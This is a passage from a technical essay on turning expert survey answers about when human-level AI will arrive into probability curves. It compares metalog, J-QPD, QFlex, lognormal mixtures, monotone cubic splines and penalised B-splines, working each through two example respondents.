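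Like the Myerson curve, the log-logistic has an end point. For the median HLMI answers, it starts at about 4.2 years and assigns zero probability to anything earlier. For A, the version on the logarithmic scale has an upper limit instead, reaching 100% at about 298 years. An analyst would rarely want to attribute such limits to a respondent.

The table compares dates that neither respondent gave. The J-QPD and the log metalog have a lower bound of 0, and the Myerson row uses the original formula with the normal quantile function.

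| Curve | A, 25% date | A, 75% date | B, 25% date | B, 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines between the points | 10.6 years | 38.8 years | 11.9 years | 130.6 years |
| Log metalog, three terms | 10.5 years | 33.1 years | infeasible | infeasible |
| J-QPD | 10.2 years | 34.2 years | 10.7 years | 52.0 years |
| Myerson | 10.8 years | 33.2 years | 10.6 years | 44.2 years |

The smooth curves differ by at most about a year for A. For B, they differ by about eight years at the 75% date, and both are far from the straight lines. In all the smooth curves, the density falls gradually after its peak, so none would be right if B had a second wave of progress in mind.

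### Sums that always rise

The metalog can become infeasible because some of its terms aren't quantile functions themselves. The third term, (p − 0.5) · logit(p), falls until the median and rises after it. If its coefficient is large enough, the metalog curve also falls over some range of p, which a quantile function can't do.

Peng, Li and Uryasev (2023), in *Mixture Quantiles Estimated by Constrained Linear Regression*, avoid this by using only ingredients that rise:

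G(p) = θ₀ + θ₁ · Q₁(p) + θ₂ · Q₂(p) + …

Each Qᵢ is a valid quantile function, such as that of the normal or the exponential distribution, and the weights θᵢ must not be negative. The sum therefore rises everywhere, so no separate check is needed. Without this restriction, Peng and colleagues often got negative weights in their numerical experiments, especially in small samples.

The "mixture" in the title averages quantile functions, whereas the usual kind averages CDFs. Suppose one curve puts the milestone close to year 10 and another close to year 100. Averaging the CDFs with equal weights gives two humps, one at each date. Averaging the quantile functions gives a single hump around year 55, a date to which both curves give almost no probability. This single hump would be a poor summary for an expert with two scenarios in mind. Peng and colleagues do allow for several humps, but they recommend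 building them from more flexible, spline-based components.

Nonnegative weights guarantee a valid curve, but they also limit which answers a sum can match. An ingredient's rise from 50% to 90%, divided by its rise from 10% to 50%, is 1 for the normal and about 2.7 for the exponential. For a sum with nonnegative weights, this ratio always lies between the smallest and largest ratios among its ingredients. B's ratio is 6.4 on the logarithmic scale, so no such sum of normal and exponential terms can pass through B's answers.

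More lopsided ingredients widen the range. *The QFlex Distribution* presents a system with three kinds of ingredient: powers of the exponential quantile function, powers of its mirror image, and powers of a uniform distribution's quantile function centred on zero. The square of the exponential quantile function has a ratio of about 10.3, which is more than B needs. Combining it with the mirror-image exponential, ln p, gives a curve for B with two positive weights:

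ln Q(p) = 2.524 + 0.099 · ln p + 0.525 · [ln(1 − p)]².

This curve passes through 10, 15 and 200 years and rises everywhere. It also rises more gradually in B's early years than the J-QPD, reaching 3.6% by year 9 instead of 0.15%. Its 75% date is about 33 years, earlier than for either curve in the table. After year 200 it flattens sharply and doesn't reach 95% until about year 1,400, compared with about year 450 for the J-QPD.

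QFlex curves can pass through any finite set of stated quantiles. A QFlex curve with no negative coefficients also always rises, and its density has a single hump. But matching a respondent's answers exactly may require negative coefficients, and then this guarantee of a rising curve no longer applies. The analyst can instead require nonnegative coefficients during the fit and accept that the curve may miss some stated points. With a metalog, the analyst corrects any failure to rise after the fit, which is more complicated.

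A different approach is to prove in advance that every curve of a certain type rises. *JPSE Proofs Preprint* announces such a proof, written with Bickel, for approximations to two Johnson quantile functions. These approximations keep only the first terms of a power series and are valid whenever the series stops at an odd order. As with QFlex, the analyst doesn't need to check each fit.

*The QFlex Distribution* also compares QFlex with the metalog on approximately 3,500 distributions from the Pearson system, a classical collection that includes the normal, gamma and beta. With a moderate number of terms, QFlex generally matched or exceeded the metalog's accuracy. This is good evidence that QFlex's simpler validity conditions reduce flexibility only a little. It is weaker evidence about expert surveys, because the comparison measures how closely each system can imitate a known curve, and a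 respondent's three answers don't come from one. With only three coefficients to fit, much of the curve's shape also depends on the choice of basis functions.

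## What does a mixture add, and what do its parts mean?

A mixture can show a second wave of progress, which none of the smooth curves fitted to B's answers so far can do. It is a weighted average of several CDFs, called components, and the analyst can place one component early and another a century later. This suits an expert who thinks in scenarios, but three answers are too few to determine the mixture. Two mixtures that both match B's answers differ by almost ten percentage points at year 40.

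### Averaging several curves

A mixture of K components has the CDF

F(t) = w₁ · F₁(t) + w₂ · F₂(t) + … + w_K · F_K(t)

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. An average of curves that each rise from 0% to 100% also rises from 0% to 100%, so every mixture is a valid distribution and the analyst never needs the feasibility check that a metalog requires. The inconvenience is that there is usually no formula for the quantile function. To find the 75% date, a computer has to search for the t at which F(t) is 75%.

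Lognormal components are a natural choice for timelines. Each has a median m and a spread s:

Fₖ(t) = Φ( ln(t / mₖ) / sₖ )

Here Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. About two thirds of a component's probability lies between its median divided by eˢ and its median multiplied by eˢ. With a median of 130 years and a spread s of 0.64, this range runs from roughly year 69 to year 247.

A mixture of K components with two parameters each has 3K − 1 parameters, of which 2K describe the components and K − 1 are weights, since the weights must sum to 1. That makes 5 parameters for two components, 8 for three and 14 for five. A mixture of three skew-normal curves, which one survey analysis has used, has 11 because each component has three parameters. An ESPAI respondent supplies three numbers, so even a mixture of two lognormals has two more parameters than there are numbers to fit.

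### When a belief has this form

Suppose B does have two scenarios in mind: HLMI within a couple of decades if current methods are enough, and after a century or more if they aren't. B's overall probability for any date is then

P(HLMI by t) = P(enough) · P(by t, if enough) + P(not enough) · P(by t, if not enough).

This is a two-component mixture. The weight is B's probability that current methods are enough, and the components are B's timelines if they are and if they are not. The formula requires that exactly one of these cases holds.

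A mixture is the wrong form when two research programmes run side by side and either could reach the milestone first. The milestone then arrives when the faster one succeeds, so for independent programmes the CDF is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂). This is at least as high as either programme's own CDF at every date, whereas a mixture's CDF always lies between those of its components. An analyst who hears "it could come from scaling or from neuroscience" should therefore find out whether the expert means rival hypotheses or parallel programmes.

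Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built the best-known AI timeline of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system and weighed six hypotheses:

| Hypothesis about the computation required | Weight |
|---|---|
| As much as a human brain performs between birth and adulthood | 5% |
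| A large neural network, with short training tasks | 20% |
| The same, with medium-length tasks | 30% |
| The same, with long tasks | 15% |
| A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| As much as all animal brains performed over the course of evolution | 10% |

Cotra did not assign the last 10% to any of the six hypotheses. The two biological extremes are roughly 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations. Cotra then estimated how much computation a developer could afford in each future year and how much algorithmic progress would lower the requirement. These estimates gave each hypothesis a probability for each year, and the weighted average of those probabilities had a median of around 2050.

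Such weights are useful in practice because people can argue about them. A reader who finds the evolution hypothesis absurd can set its weight to zero and recompute the timeline. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, partly because short training tasks had come to seem more plausible to her. Some of her components, though, are regions of a continuous scale rather than rival scenarios. She divided training tasks into short, medium and long, but she could have used two regions or five.

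### Components that only bend the curve

An analyst can also use a mixture purely for its flexibility. For example, a mixture fits Respondent A's answers if it puts 28% of the weight on a lognormal with median 6.5 years and spread 0.70, and 72% on one with median 26.1 years and spread 0.60. This mixture reaches 25% at about 10 years and 75% at about 33, both within about a year of the J-QPD and the log metalog. The two components overlap so much that the density has no noticeable second peak.

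The fit includes an early component only because a single lognormal can't be lopsided in the way A's answers require. It would be a mistake to report that A sees a 28% chance of an early breakthrough, because A never said that. The weights in the fit look exactly like Cotra's, but she set hers first and derived the curve from them.

One way to tell the two kinds of component apart is to ask whether the expert could have stated the weight without seeing the fitted curve. Another is to work out how the weight should change as time passes. If the milestone has not arrived by year T, Bayes' rule gives component k a new weight proportional to wₖ · (1 − Fₖ(T)), so components that predicted an early arrival lose weight to those that predicted a later one. The new weight is a claim the expert can accept or reject only if the component stands for a hypothesis rather than just bending the curve.

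### Two mixtures for respondent B

An analyst can match B's dates of 10, 15 and 200 years by freely choosing two of the five parameters, such as the weight of the early component and the spread of the late one, and solving for the other three.

If the early component has a weight of 0.6, it must account for B's first two answers alone, because the late component contributes almost nothing before year 15. The early component must reach 0.1 / 0.6, or 16.7%, by year 10 and 0.5 / 0.6, or 83.3%, by year 15. These probabilities are equally far from 50%, so its median lies halfway between the two dates on the logarithmic scale, at √(10 · 15) = 12.25 years. Its spread is 0.21. By year 200 the early component has contributed its full 60%, so the late one must supply another 30 points, which is 75% of its weight of 0.4. With a spread of 0.64, the late component's median is 130 years.

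Starting from a weight of 0.7 instead gives an early component with median 13.0 and spread 0.25. If the late component has a spread of 0.67, its median is 150 years. With these rounded parameters, both mixtures match B's answers to within about 0.3 percentage points, and adjusting the parameters slightly removes the remaining difference.

| Probability by | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
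|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Year 15 | 50% | 50% |
| Year 25 | 60% | 70% |
| Year 40 | 61% | 71% |
| Year 100 | 74% | 78% |
| Year 200 | 90% | 90% |

Both curves have the second wave that the earlier ones lacked. In the first mixture, the density peaks at about 9.5 percentage points a year around year 12, drops to about 0.05 around year 25 and climbs back to 0.24 around year 86. The first mixture reaches 75% in year 106 and the second in year 78, compared with year 52 for the J-QPD. Both mixtures also give more sensible probabilities for B's first decade, with 4% or 5% by year 9 compared with 0.15% for the J-QPD.

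These two are only examples. The early weight can lie anywhere from just over 0.5 to about 0.9, and the probability at year 40 rises with it from about 51% to about 90%. B's answers alone limit this probability to between 50% and 90%, so assuming a mixture of two lognormals rules out almost nothing more at that date. Any precision in the fitted curve comes from the two parameters the analyst picked.

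### What to ask B next

One more answer from B could show which of the two mixtures fits better. The simplest thing to ask for is B's probability for a date between year 25 and year 50, where the curves are about nine or ten percentage points apart. But many people round to the nearest 10%, so a reply of 65% or "about two thirds" wouldn't help much.

A better way to tell the two mixtures apart is to ask B how likely HLMI is to arrive by year 40 if it has not arrived by year 15. The first mixture implies 23% and the second 41%. The answers differ because, by Bayes' rule, fifteen years without HLMI would cut the weight of the early component from 60% to 20% in the first mixture, but only from 70% to 40% in the second. Asking when B expects HLMI if it has not arrived by year 25 would help little, because the median answers would be about 131 and 149 years, and few people have opinions that precise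 about the next century.

B's answers to these questions don't establish that B thinks in scenarios. To find that out, the interviewer has to ask B to describe the scenarios and then give a probability for each. Asking for the extra date is still useful because it provides a check on the weight. If B gives current methods a 60% chance of being enough but puts HLMI at 74% by year 40, the late scenario must begin much earlier than in either mixture above, for example with a median of 73 years and a spread of 1.5.

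### Forecasts that people enter as mixtures

On Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts and receive scores for them, forecasters can build a mixture. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) describes the density that a user submits as a weighted sum of up to five logistic curves. The user starts with one curve, drags handles to change its centre and width, and can then add others, each with its own weight. The graph changes as the handles move, so users see the curve before they submit it, unlike ESPAI respondents.

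Metaculus' FAQ also gives the limit as five curves. The site's help page on forecasting mentions adding as many as four, which would make five with the one already on the screen.

Metaculus let users combine several curves in one forecast mainly for flexibility. According to *New feature*, the post that announced the option, some forecasts need fat tails and others have their most likely values at opposite ends of the range. Before that, a user had a single curve, and the probability of a result outside the range depended on how much of that curve lay beyond the edge, according to Metaculus' *Numerical question updates*. With several components, a user can move one past the last date on the scale and use its weight to set the out-of-range probability.

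The form doesn't record what a component stands for. One user's second component may represent a scenario in which current methods fail, while another's may only fatten the tail. Metaculus comes closer to recording scenarios with its conditional pairs, in which users forecast how likely one event is if another happens and if it doesn't. Combined with a forecast for the condition itself, these two forecasts give one point on a mixture whose components represent scenarios. With B's first mixture, the calculation for year 40 would be 0.6 · 100% + 0.4 · 3% ≈ 61%. In the format the FAQ describes, both questions must have yes-or-no answers, so a full curve would need one pair for each date.

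The Metaculus API doesn't require a mixture. For a continuous question, it accepts a list of 201 CDF values spaced across the range. Each value must exceed the one before by at least 0.00005, and no step may be larger than 0.2. Almost any rising curve qualifies, including a metalog or a set of straight lines. The documentation suggests joining one's percentiles with straight lines and then adding a small uniform component so that the curve rises everywhere. The result is a mixture, though the uniform component has no meaning. Because of the minimum step, about 1% of the probability is always spread evenly over the range.

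Forecasters cannot rule out a value completely because of this floor and the endless tails of logistic curves. McAndrew and colleagues examined 1,275 forecasts that 442 people made about the 2022 mpox outbreak. The crowd gave some probability to case totals lower than those already reported, and one commenter estimated that 35% of the community's probability was on impossible numbers. The researchers recommend letting forecasters mark the possible range first.

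They also found that several questions used a logarithmic scale, on which a forecast could look reasonable to the person drawing it but have a very long upper tail in ordinary numbers. They suspect that many users didn't intend this, but haven't tested it. An analyst who fits lognormal components to timelines could introduce the same unintended tail, so it makes sense to show the expert the fitted curve in calendar years.

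### How closely mixtures copy real forecasts

The largest test of the format comes from epidemiology. In *Mixture Distributions for Probabilistic Forecasts of Disease Outbreaks*, Wadsworth, Niemi and Reich (2023) took forecasts that modelling teams had already submitted and fitted mixtures of one to five normal curves to each. The components of each mixture shared one standard deviation, which reduces the number of parameters from 3K − 1 to 2K for a mixture of K curves. Even with this restriction, a mixture with enough components can approximate any continuous distribution as closely as desired.

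The first set came from the flu competition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where teams divided the possible outcomes into narrow bins and gave each bin a probability. The researchers sampled 1,141 of the 869,638 forecasts and could fit 1,103 of them. They then compared the probability each team had given to the bin containing the true outcome with that bin's probability under the fitted mixture. The correlation between the two was 0.58 with one component, 0.74 with two, 0.83 with three and 0.89 with five.

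The second set came from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where each forecast consisted of 7 or 23 quantiles. This set is the closer parallel to ESPAI, because in both the analyst sees only points on a CDF. Wadsworth and colleagues selected 2,676 forecasts of US deaths and analysed 2,319, after dropping those with fitting problems or missing outcomes. They minimised the squared error between stated and fitted probabilities, as AI Impacts does with its gamma curves. The largest total error for any forecast fell from 0.53 with one component to 0.16 with three and 0.06 with five.

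| Number of components | Flu: correlation at the true outcome | COVID-19: largest squared error | COVID-19: correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.9995 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.9996 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.9998 |

The last column compares the accuracy score of each original forecast with that of its fitted copy. One normal curve already reproduced the scores almost perfectly, so the extra components improved the fit of some badly fitted individual forecasts but made practically no difference to the evaluation. The gamma seems to behave similarly in ESPAI, where its worst errors are for individuals.

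Wadsworth and colleagues recommend mixtures as a standard format for such projects, partly because a weighted average of mixtures is also a mixture, which makes pooling easy. Their study supports the narrower claim that mixtures can copy forecasts closely. It doesn't test whether a mixture predicts outbreaks better than the forecast it copies. More parameters should usually give a closer copy, but there are exceptions. For one group of four-week flu forecasts from April 2015, the correlation at the true outcome fell from 0.83 with three components to 0.72 with five. The fitting program was improving the match across all the bins, so the match could still get worse in the bin containing the true outcome.

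The study also had 23 quantiles to fit, which can reasonably determine the 10 parameters of five components with a shared spread. The three answers from an AI survey can't determine even the four parameters of the two-component version.

### What goes wrong in the fitting

If the analyst fixes the components in advance and fits only the weights, the error has a single lowest value, which a standard program will find. If the medians and spreads vary too, the program has to improve the fit in small steps from some starting point, and it can stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the fit worse even though a better fit exists elsewhere. Also, if two components start with the same median, spread and weight, a program that follows the slope of the error changes both identically at every step, so they never separate and the result is an ordinary lognormal.

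Analysts usually run the search from several starting points and keep the best result. This isn't enough for B's three answers, because many mixtures fit them exactly and the starting point determines which one the program returns. The search can fail even with richer data, and Wadsworth and colleagues dropped 38 of their flu forecasts because it never converged.

Component labels can also swap between runs. Exchanging the two components of B's mixture, weights included, leaves the curve unchanged, so the early component may be number 1 in one run and number 2 in the next. A mixture of five components has 120 equivalent labellings. Swapping doesn't affect the forecast, but it makes parameter summaries that rely on the labels misleading. For B, averaging "the median of component 1" over two such runs would give about 71 years, which is halfway between 12.25 and 130 and typical of neither scenario.

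Wadsworth and colleagues prevented swaps by forcing the means into increasing order. Their program searched for the first mean and for the logarithms of the gaps between successive means, so each gap was automatically positive. Ordering makes the labels consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that each component corresponds to a scenario the respondent had in mind. The earliest component may represent a scaling scenario for one respondent and a slight lopsidedness in the curve for another.

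The most serious fault is a component that shrinks to a spike. When a mixture is fitted to individual observations by maximum likelihood, the likelihood grows without limit if one component is centred on a single observation and its spread shrinks towards zero. When the mixture is fitted to points on a CDF, the error can't improve without limit, but it also doesn't penalise a spike that falls between two stated dates.

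B's answers allow this. A mixture with 35% of its weight on a single day in year 12 and the other 65% on a lognormal with median 45 years and spread 1.47 matches all three answers. It would still match them if the spike were on any other day between years 10 and 15. At year 40 the mixture gives 66%, which is between the values from the two earlier mixtures, so a reader who checked only that date would notice nothing odd.

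The simplest protection is to set a minimum spread for every component. The shared spread in the outbreak study has a similar effect, because one component can't collapse unless all the others do. For B, a shared spread of 0.25 still allows an exact match, with 70% of the weight on a median of 13 years and 30% on a median of 180. The late scenario then has two thirds of its probability between about 140 and 231 years from now, which is oddly precise for an event that distant.

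## How is a curve built from splines?

A spline joins each neighbouring pair of stated points with its own piece of curve, so it can match any set of valid answers exactly, including B's. The analyst still has to choose how the pieces bend. For A, sensible choices put the probability of HLMI by year 30 anywhere from 63% to 70%. For B, they put the probability by year 40 at about 55% to 77%.

### Straight lines and maximum entropy

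The simplest spline joins the points with straight lines. The slope of each line, Δ, is the rise in probability divided by the number of years. For A, Δ is about 1.33 percentage points a year between years 20 and 50, so the probability by year 30 is 50% + 10 · 1.33%, or about 63%.

The CDF is continuous, but its density is a step function. A's density halves at year 20, and B's drops far more sharply at year 15. The jumps are at the stated dates only because the survey asked about 10%, 50% and 90%. If it had asked about 25% and 75% instead, they would be elsewhere.

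Entropy still gives a reasonable argument for straight lines. The entropy of a density f, −∫ f(t) ln f(t) dt, is higher when the probability is more evenly spread. An analyst who wants to add as little as possible to the expert's answers can choose the distribution with the highest entropy that still matches them. That distribution spreads the probability evenly between each pair of neighbouring dates, so its cumulative curve is a straight line between them. Bajgiran, Mardikoraem and Soofi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Distributions with Quantile Information*, derive this result and describe the density as a histogram with bins of unequal width.

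TU Delft's *How to construct experts' distributions* teaches the same construction to students of expert judgment. In its example, an expert assigns a 45% probability to the range from 10 to 40. The answer doesn't indicate that any value in the range is more likely than another, so the course treats them all as equally likely.

Entropy depends on the scale used to measure time, so "adding as little as possible" is not fully neutral. An analyst who uses log years instead of years gets a curve that is straight on the logarithmic scale. It gives A a probability of 68% by year 30 instead of 63%, and 30% by year 10 instead of 23%. Each curve has maximum entropy on its own scale, and A expressed no preference between them. The method also needs a first and a last date, because 10% can't be spread evenly over an endless future.

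In *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions*, Hadlock and Bickel object that flat pieces misrepresent an expert whose knowledge is smooth and continuous, and that they can't produce a bell shape. That seems right for A, who presumably doesn't think the chance of HLMI arriving in a given month suddenly halves after year 20. But straight lines are easy to check by hand and always valid, so they are a useful baseline for the smoother curves.

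### A smooth curve that never falls

To remove the jumps, the analyst can replace each line with a cubic polynomial and make neighbouring cubics agree on the slope where they meet. Suppose a piece runs from the stated point (t₁, p₁) to (t₂, p₂). Let h = t₂ − t₁, let s = (t − t₁) / h be the fraction of the way across, and let m₁ and m₂ be the slopes at the two ends. The cubic Hermite formula is

F(t) = (1 − 3s² + 2s³) · p₁ + (3s² − 2s³) · p₂ + (s − 2s² + s³) · h · m₁ + (s³ − s²) · h · m₂

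The curve has value p₁ and slope m₁ at s = 0, and value p₂ and slope m₂ at s = 1. The stated points determine everything except the slopes, so the analyst has to choose a slope at each point.

A careless choice of slopes can produce an invalid CDF. One natural rule is to give each middle point the average slope of the lines on either side, and each end point the slope of its only line. For B, this makes the slope at year 15 about 4.1 percentage points a year, the average of 8 and 0.2. That is 19 times as steep as the line from year 15 to year 200, so the cubic rises to about 171% around year 82 before falling back to 90% at year 200.

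Fritsch and Carlson worked out in *Monotone Piecewise Cubic Interpolation* (1980) exactly which slopes keep a cubic from falling. Their conditions depend only on how steep the ends are compared with the straight line, so let a = m₁ / Δ and b = m₂ / Δ. The density along the piece is then

F′(t) = Δ · [ a(1 − 4s + 3s²) + b(3s² − 2s) + 6s(1 − s) ]

If a and b are both 3, the expression simplifies to 3Δ(1 − 2s)². This is zero halfway across and positive everywhere else, so the curve is flat at the midpoint but never falls. If both ends were any steeper, it would fall in the middle. More generally, the curve never falls if a and b both lie between 0 and 3, a sufficient condition that *Simulation-Based Inference with Quantile Regression* (2024) quotes from Fritsch and Carlson.

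The appendix to *Learning Probability Distributions in Macroeconomics and Finance* (2022) sets out a full recipe for CDFs:

1. Compute Δ for every pair of neighbouring points.
2. Set the slope at each middle point to the average of the two lines beside it, and the slope at each end point to that of its only line.
3. For each piece, compute a² + b². If it exceeds 9, multiply both slopes by 3 / √(a² + b²).
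4. Put the slopes into the Hermite formula.

For A, the largest a² + b² is 3.25, so nothing needs correcting. For B, step 3 cuts the slope at year 15 from 4.1 percentage points a year to 0.65. The corrected curve rises throughout and reaches 64% by year 40, whereas joining the points with straight lines gives 55%.

### The choice of slopes

Step 2 is only one option. The documentation page *Piecewise Monotone Interpolation*, written for the Python library splines, describes several others. Fritsch and Carlson themselves suggested a "three-point difference", which takes the slope of a parabola through a point and its two neighbours. The most widely available rule today is PCHIP, which is built into the Python package SciPy. At a middle point, it uses a weighted harmonic mean of the two lines:

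(w₁ + w₂) / m = w₁ / Δ₁ + w₂ / Δ₂, with w₁ = h₁ + 2h₂ and w₂ = 2h₁ + h₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are the lengths of the two intervals in years. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its inputs. Each weight is at least a third of the total, so m cannot exceed three times the smaller Δ, and no correction step is needed.

For A, the choice of rule changes the probability by year 30 by a few points:

| How the analyst sets the slopes for A | Slope at year 20 | Slope at year 50 | Probability by year 30 |
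|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at every point | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Average of neighbouring lines | 2.0 points a year | 1.3 | 66% |
| PCHIP | 1.8 | 0.4 | 68% |
| Three-point difference | 2.2 | 0.4 | 69% |

With only three points, the three-point difference at the middle and its one-sided version at the ends are all slopes of the same parabola, so A's whole curve between years 5 and 50 is that parabola. Much of the variation comes from the slope at year 50, which differs a lot between the second row and the last two. PCHIP sets an end slope from the last two intervals, so A's answer about the 10% date affects the curve's slope at the 90% date. The splines documentation calls this awkward and offers a different end rule, which also gives A about 68%.

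Compared with the distributions that analysts build directly from the stated points, the PCHIP curve looks ordinary:

| Curve for A | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 23% | 37% | 63% | 77% |
| Monotone cubic, PCHIP slopes | 25% | 39% | 68% | 82% |
| J-QPD | 25% | 38% | 69% | 82% |
| Log metalog | 24% | 37% | 70% | 83% |

The three smooth curves are never more than three points apart. The straight lines are about five points or more below them at years 30 and 40, because the smooth curves have more of the probability early in that interval, where the density is still falling from its peak.

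A monotone cubic can also fit answers that are difficult for the J-QPD and the metalog, such as uneven probabilities and answers of 0% or 100%. If a respondent gives the same probability for two dates, the cubic stays flat between them. These properties make the method practical for the fixed-years half of ESPAI.

### Kinks and zeros in the density

The weakness of monotone cubics is that they can leave kinks in the density. Neighbouring pieces of the CDF have the same slope where they meet, so the density has no jumps, but that slope can change at a different rate on each side. A's PCHIP density falls from 2.5 points a year at year 15 to 1.8 at year 20, then hardly moves for the next five years. The kink at year 20 is obvious in a plot of the density but hidden in a plot of the CDF. *Simulation-Based Inference with Quantile Regression* reports "notable artifacts" in densities from PCHIP,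 which it attributes to fitting polynomials to a tail that declines exponentially. Where necessary, it fits exponential-type tails within the intervals instead.

The density can also fall to zero at dates the expert never ruled out. The extreme case is to set every slope to zero, which *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference on Bivariate Extremes* (2009) describes as valid but not very smooth. A's density would then be zero at years 5, 20 and 50, the dates A named.

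An analyst would have no good reason to do that to A, but PCHIP does something similar to B. Its formula for the end slope gives a negative number at year 200, so the rule replaces it with zero. B's density therefore declines from year 15 onwards and reaches zero at year 200, even though 10% of B's probability lies after that year. Any tail the analyst attaches must either rise from a density of zero or begin with a jump.

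### The distfromq package

One way to avoid a bad join is to choose the tail before the spline. The R package *distfromq* (Ray and Gerding, 2024) does this. It takes a list of probabilities and dates, fits a monotone cubic Hermite spline between them and attaches a tail from a standard family, such as the normal or lognormal, at each end. In the package's code, the slope at each middle point is the average of the slopes of the straight lines to its two neighbours. The end slopes equal the density of the tail where it meets the spline, unless the correction that prevents the curve from falling reduces them. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) used the same combination of spline and tails to get densities from forecasts that consisted only of quantiles.

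A's probability by year 30 is about 68% with either normal tails (the default) or lognormal tails. The choice of tail affects the interior of the curve through the end slope, but here by less than a percentage point.

Finding the date for a given probability means inverting the spline, which Ray and Gerding found numerically unreliable. So by default, the package evaluates the spline at 20 extra dates between each pair of stated dates and joins the results with straight lines. This barely changes the CDF, but the density becomes a staircase again, with steps about 0.7 years wide for A before year 20 and 1.4 years wide after it. Users who want a continuous density can turn off this straight-line approximation.

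If a forecaster gives the same date for several probabilities, *distfromq* treats the difference between the lowest and highest of those probabilities as a lump of probability on that date. It removes the lump, rescales the remaining probabilities, fits the spline to them and puts the lump back. The CDF then has a vertical step, and the package does not compute a density. With lognormal tails, a date of zero counts as a lump at zero.

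This is reasonable for case counts, where an outcome of exactly zero may be quite likely, but for timelines it is usually a misreading. Someone who types 5, 20 and 20 years probably rounded, or didn't think hard about the 90% date. When the repeated date is the last one, the package also puts the whole upper tail on it, so this respondent's curve would give a 50% chance of HLMI arriving exactly 20 years from the survey and no chance of it arriving later. With three answers, any repeated date is the first or the last, so this problem would come up whenever a date is repeated. An analyst would do better to move the dates slightly apart or treat them as approximate.

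### Penalised B-splines

A monotone cubic has knots only at the stated points, so it has little freedom to smooth out its kinks, whereas a B-spline curve can have dozens of knots. A B-spline curve is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions, each made of polynomial pieces and nonzero only over a few neighbouring intervals. When the curve is a CDF, the analyst can keep it from falling by requiring each weight to be at least as large as the one before.

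So many weights can't be determined by three answers. The usual remedy is a penalty, an extra term in the quantity to be minimised that favours some shapes over others. Bornkamp (2023), in *SEL*, offers an R package for a method that he and Katja Ickstadt published in 2009, and Azzolina, Berchialla and colleagues (2022), in *A Bayesian Sample Size Estimation Procedure Based on a B-Splines Semiparametric Elicitation Method*, applied it to a planned trial of a treatment for children with urinary tract infections. They minimise

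Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))² + φ · ∫ f(t)² dt

The first term measures how far the curve is from the stated points. The second is smallest when the density f is uniform over the allowed range, so a larger φ pulls the curve towards a uniform distribution. Both terms are quadratic in the weights and the constraints on the weights are linear. Finding the weights is therefore a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably without stopping at a local optimum.

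The curve's smoothness comes from the B-splines, not the penalty, so it depends on the number of knots. If F could take any form, the minimizing curve would have a flat density between the stated points, as in the maximum-entropy solution. Bornkamp also lets users require a single peak or a density that only falls.

Azzolina and colleagues describe setting φ by choosing how large an average squared miss, Δ*, to accept. Their default is half the average squared miss of a uniform distribution. For A, with an allowed range of 0 to 100 years, that is 0.042, which corresponds to typical misses of about 20 percentage points. This is too large if the reason for switching from a gamma distribution was to fit A's answers more closely.

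Timelines pose a further problem because the curve needs a last possible date. The penalty pulls the curve towards an even spread of probability over all the years up to that date. Over 1,000 years, an even spread would give a 90% chance that HLMI takes more than a century.

### Starting from a base distribution

A variant of the method deals with both problems by changing the scale first. The analyst picks a base distribution with CDF G, such as a lognormal, as a rough first guess at the forecast, and then proceeds as follows:

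1. Convert each stated date to xᵢ = G(tᵢ), which lies between 0 and 1.
2. Find a rising B-spline curve H from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that passes exactly through every point (xᵢ, pᵢ).
3. Convert back to years with F(t) = H(G(t)). The density is g(t) · H′(G(t)), where g is the density of the base.

If the base already matched every answer, H could be the diagonal line H(x) = x. Many other curves also pass through the points, and the method chooses the one that minimises

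∫ (H(x) − x)² dx + λ · ∫ H″(x)² dx + μ · ∫ H′(x)² dx

The first term keeps H near the diagonal, and so keeps the forecast near the base. The λ term penalises rapid changes in the density. The μ term penalises uneven density, and so discourages stretches where the density is close to zero. The stated points enter as linear constraints, so this is again a quadratic program, but now the curve must match every answer exactly. The curve also needs no last date, because the base already covers the whole future.

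With a lognormal base that has a median of 20 years and a spread of 0.9, A's dates become 0.062, 0.5 and 0.846. H must equal 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 at those values. The resulting points are close to the diagonal, so H barely has to bend.

The penalties matter much more when the base fits badly. Suppose the stated dates are 0.28, 2.82 and 3.60 years, and the base is a lognormal with a median of 1 year and a spread of 1. The base gives these dates probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.90, so H must rise by 0.40 between 0.85 and 0.90.

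| Knots | Degree of the pieces | λ | μ | Resulting density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | none | none | Irregular early bump, then zero for much of the time before year 3 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.01 | 5 | Smooth, with no stretch at zero |
| 30 | 4 | 0.03 | 5 | The stretch at zero returns |

The stronger smoothing from the larger λ may have caused the last result, though the number of knots and the degree changed too. The smoothest curve that climbs so steeply in one place would tend to dip just beforehand, and since H isn't allowed to fall, it runs flat instead, and a flat CDF means zero density. There is no automatic rule for choosing λ, μ and the number of knots, and small changes to them can determine whether a forecast rules out several years. An analyst could tune them by eye for one forecast but hardly for thousands of survey responses.

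The base must also be on the right scale. With the same lognormal as in the table, A's dates would become 0.946, 0.9986 and 0.99995, leaving the spline almost no room to vary between them. A practical version would have to fit the base to each respondent first.

Even a well-scaled base affects the result. As μ grows, H approaches straight lines between the points, which makes the effect easy to calculate. The bases below all have the respondent's own median:

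| Base distribution | A by year 30 | B by year 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None (straight lines in years) | 63% | 55% |
| Exponential | 68% | 77% |
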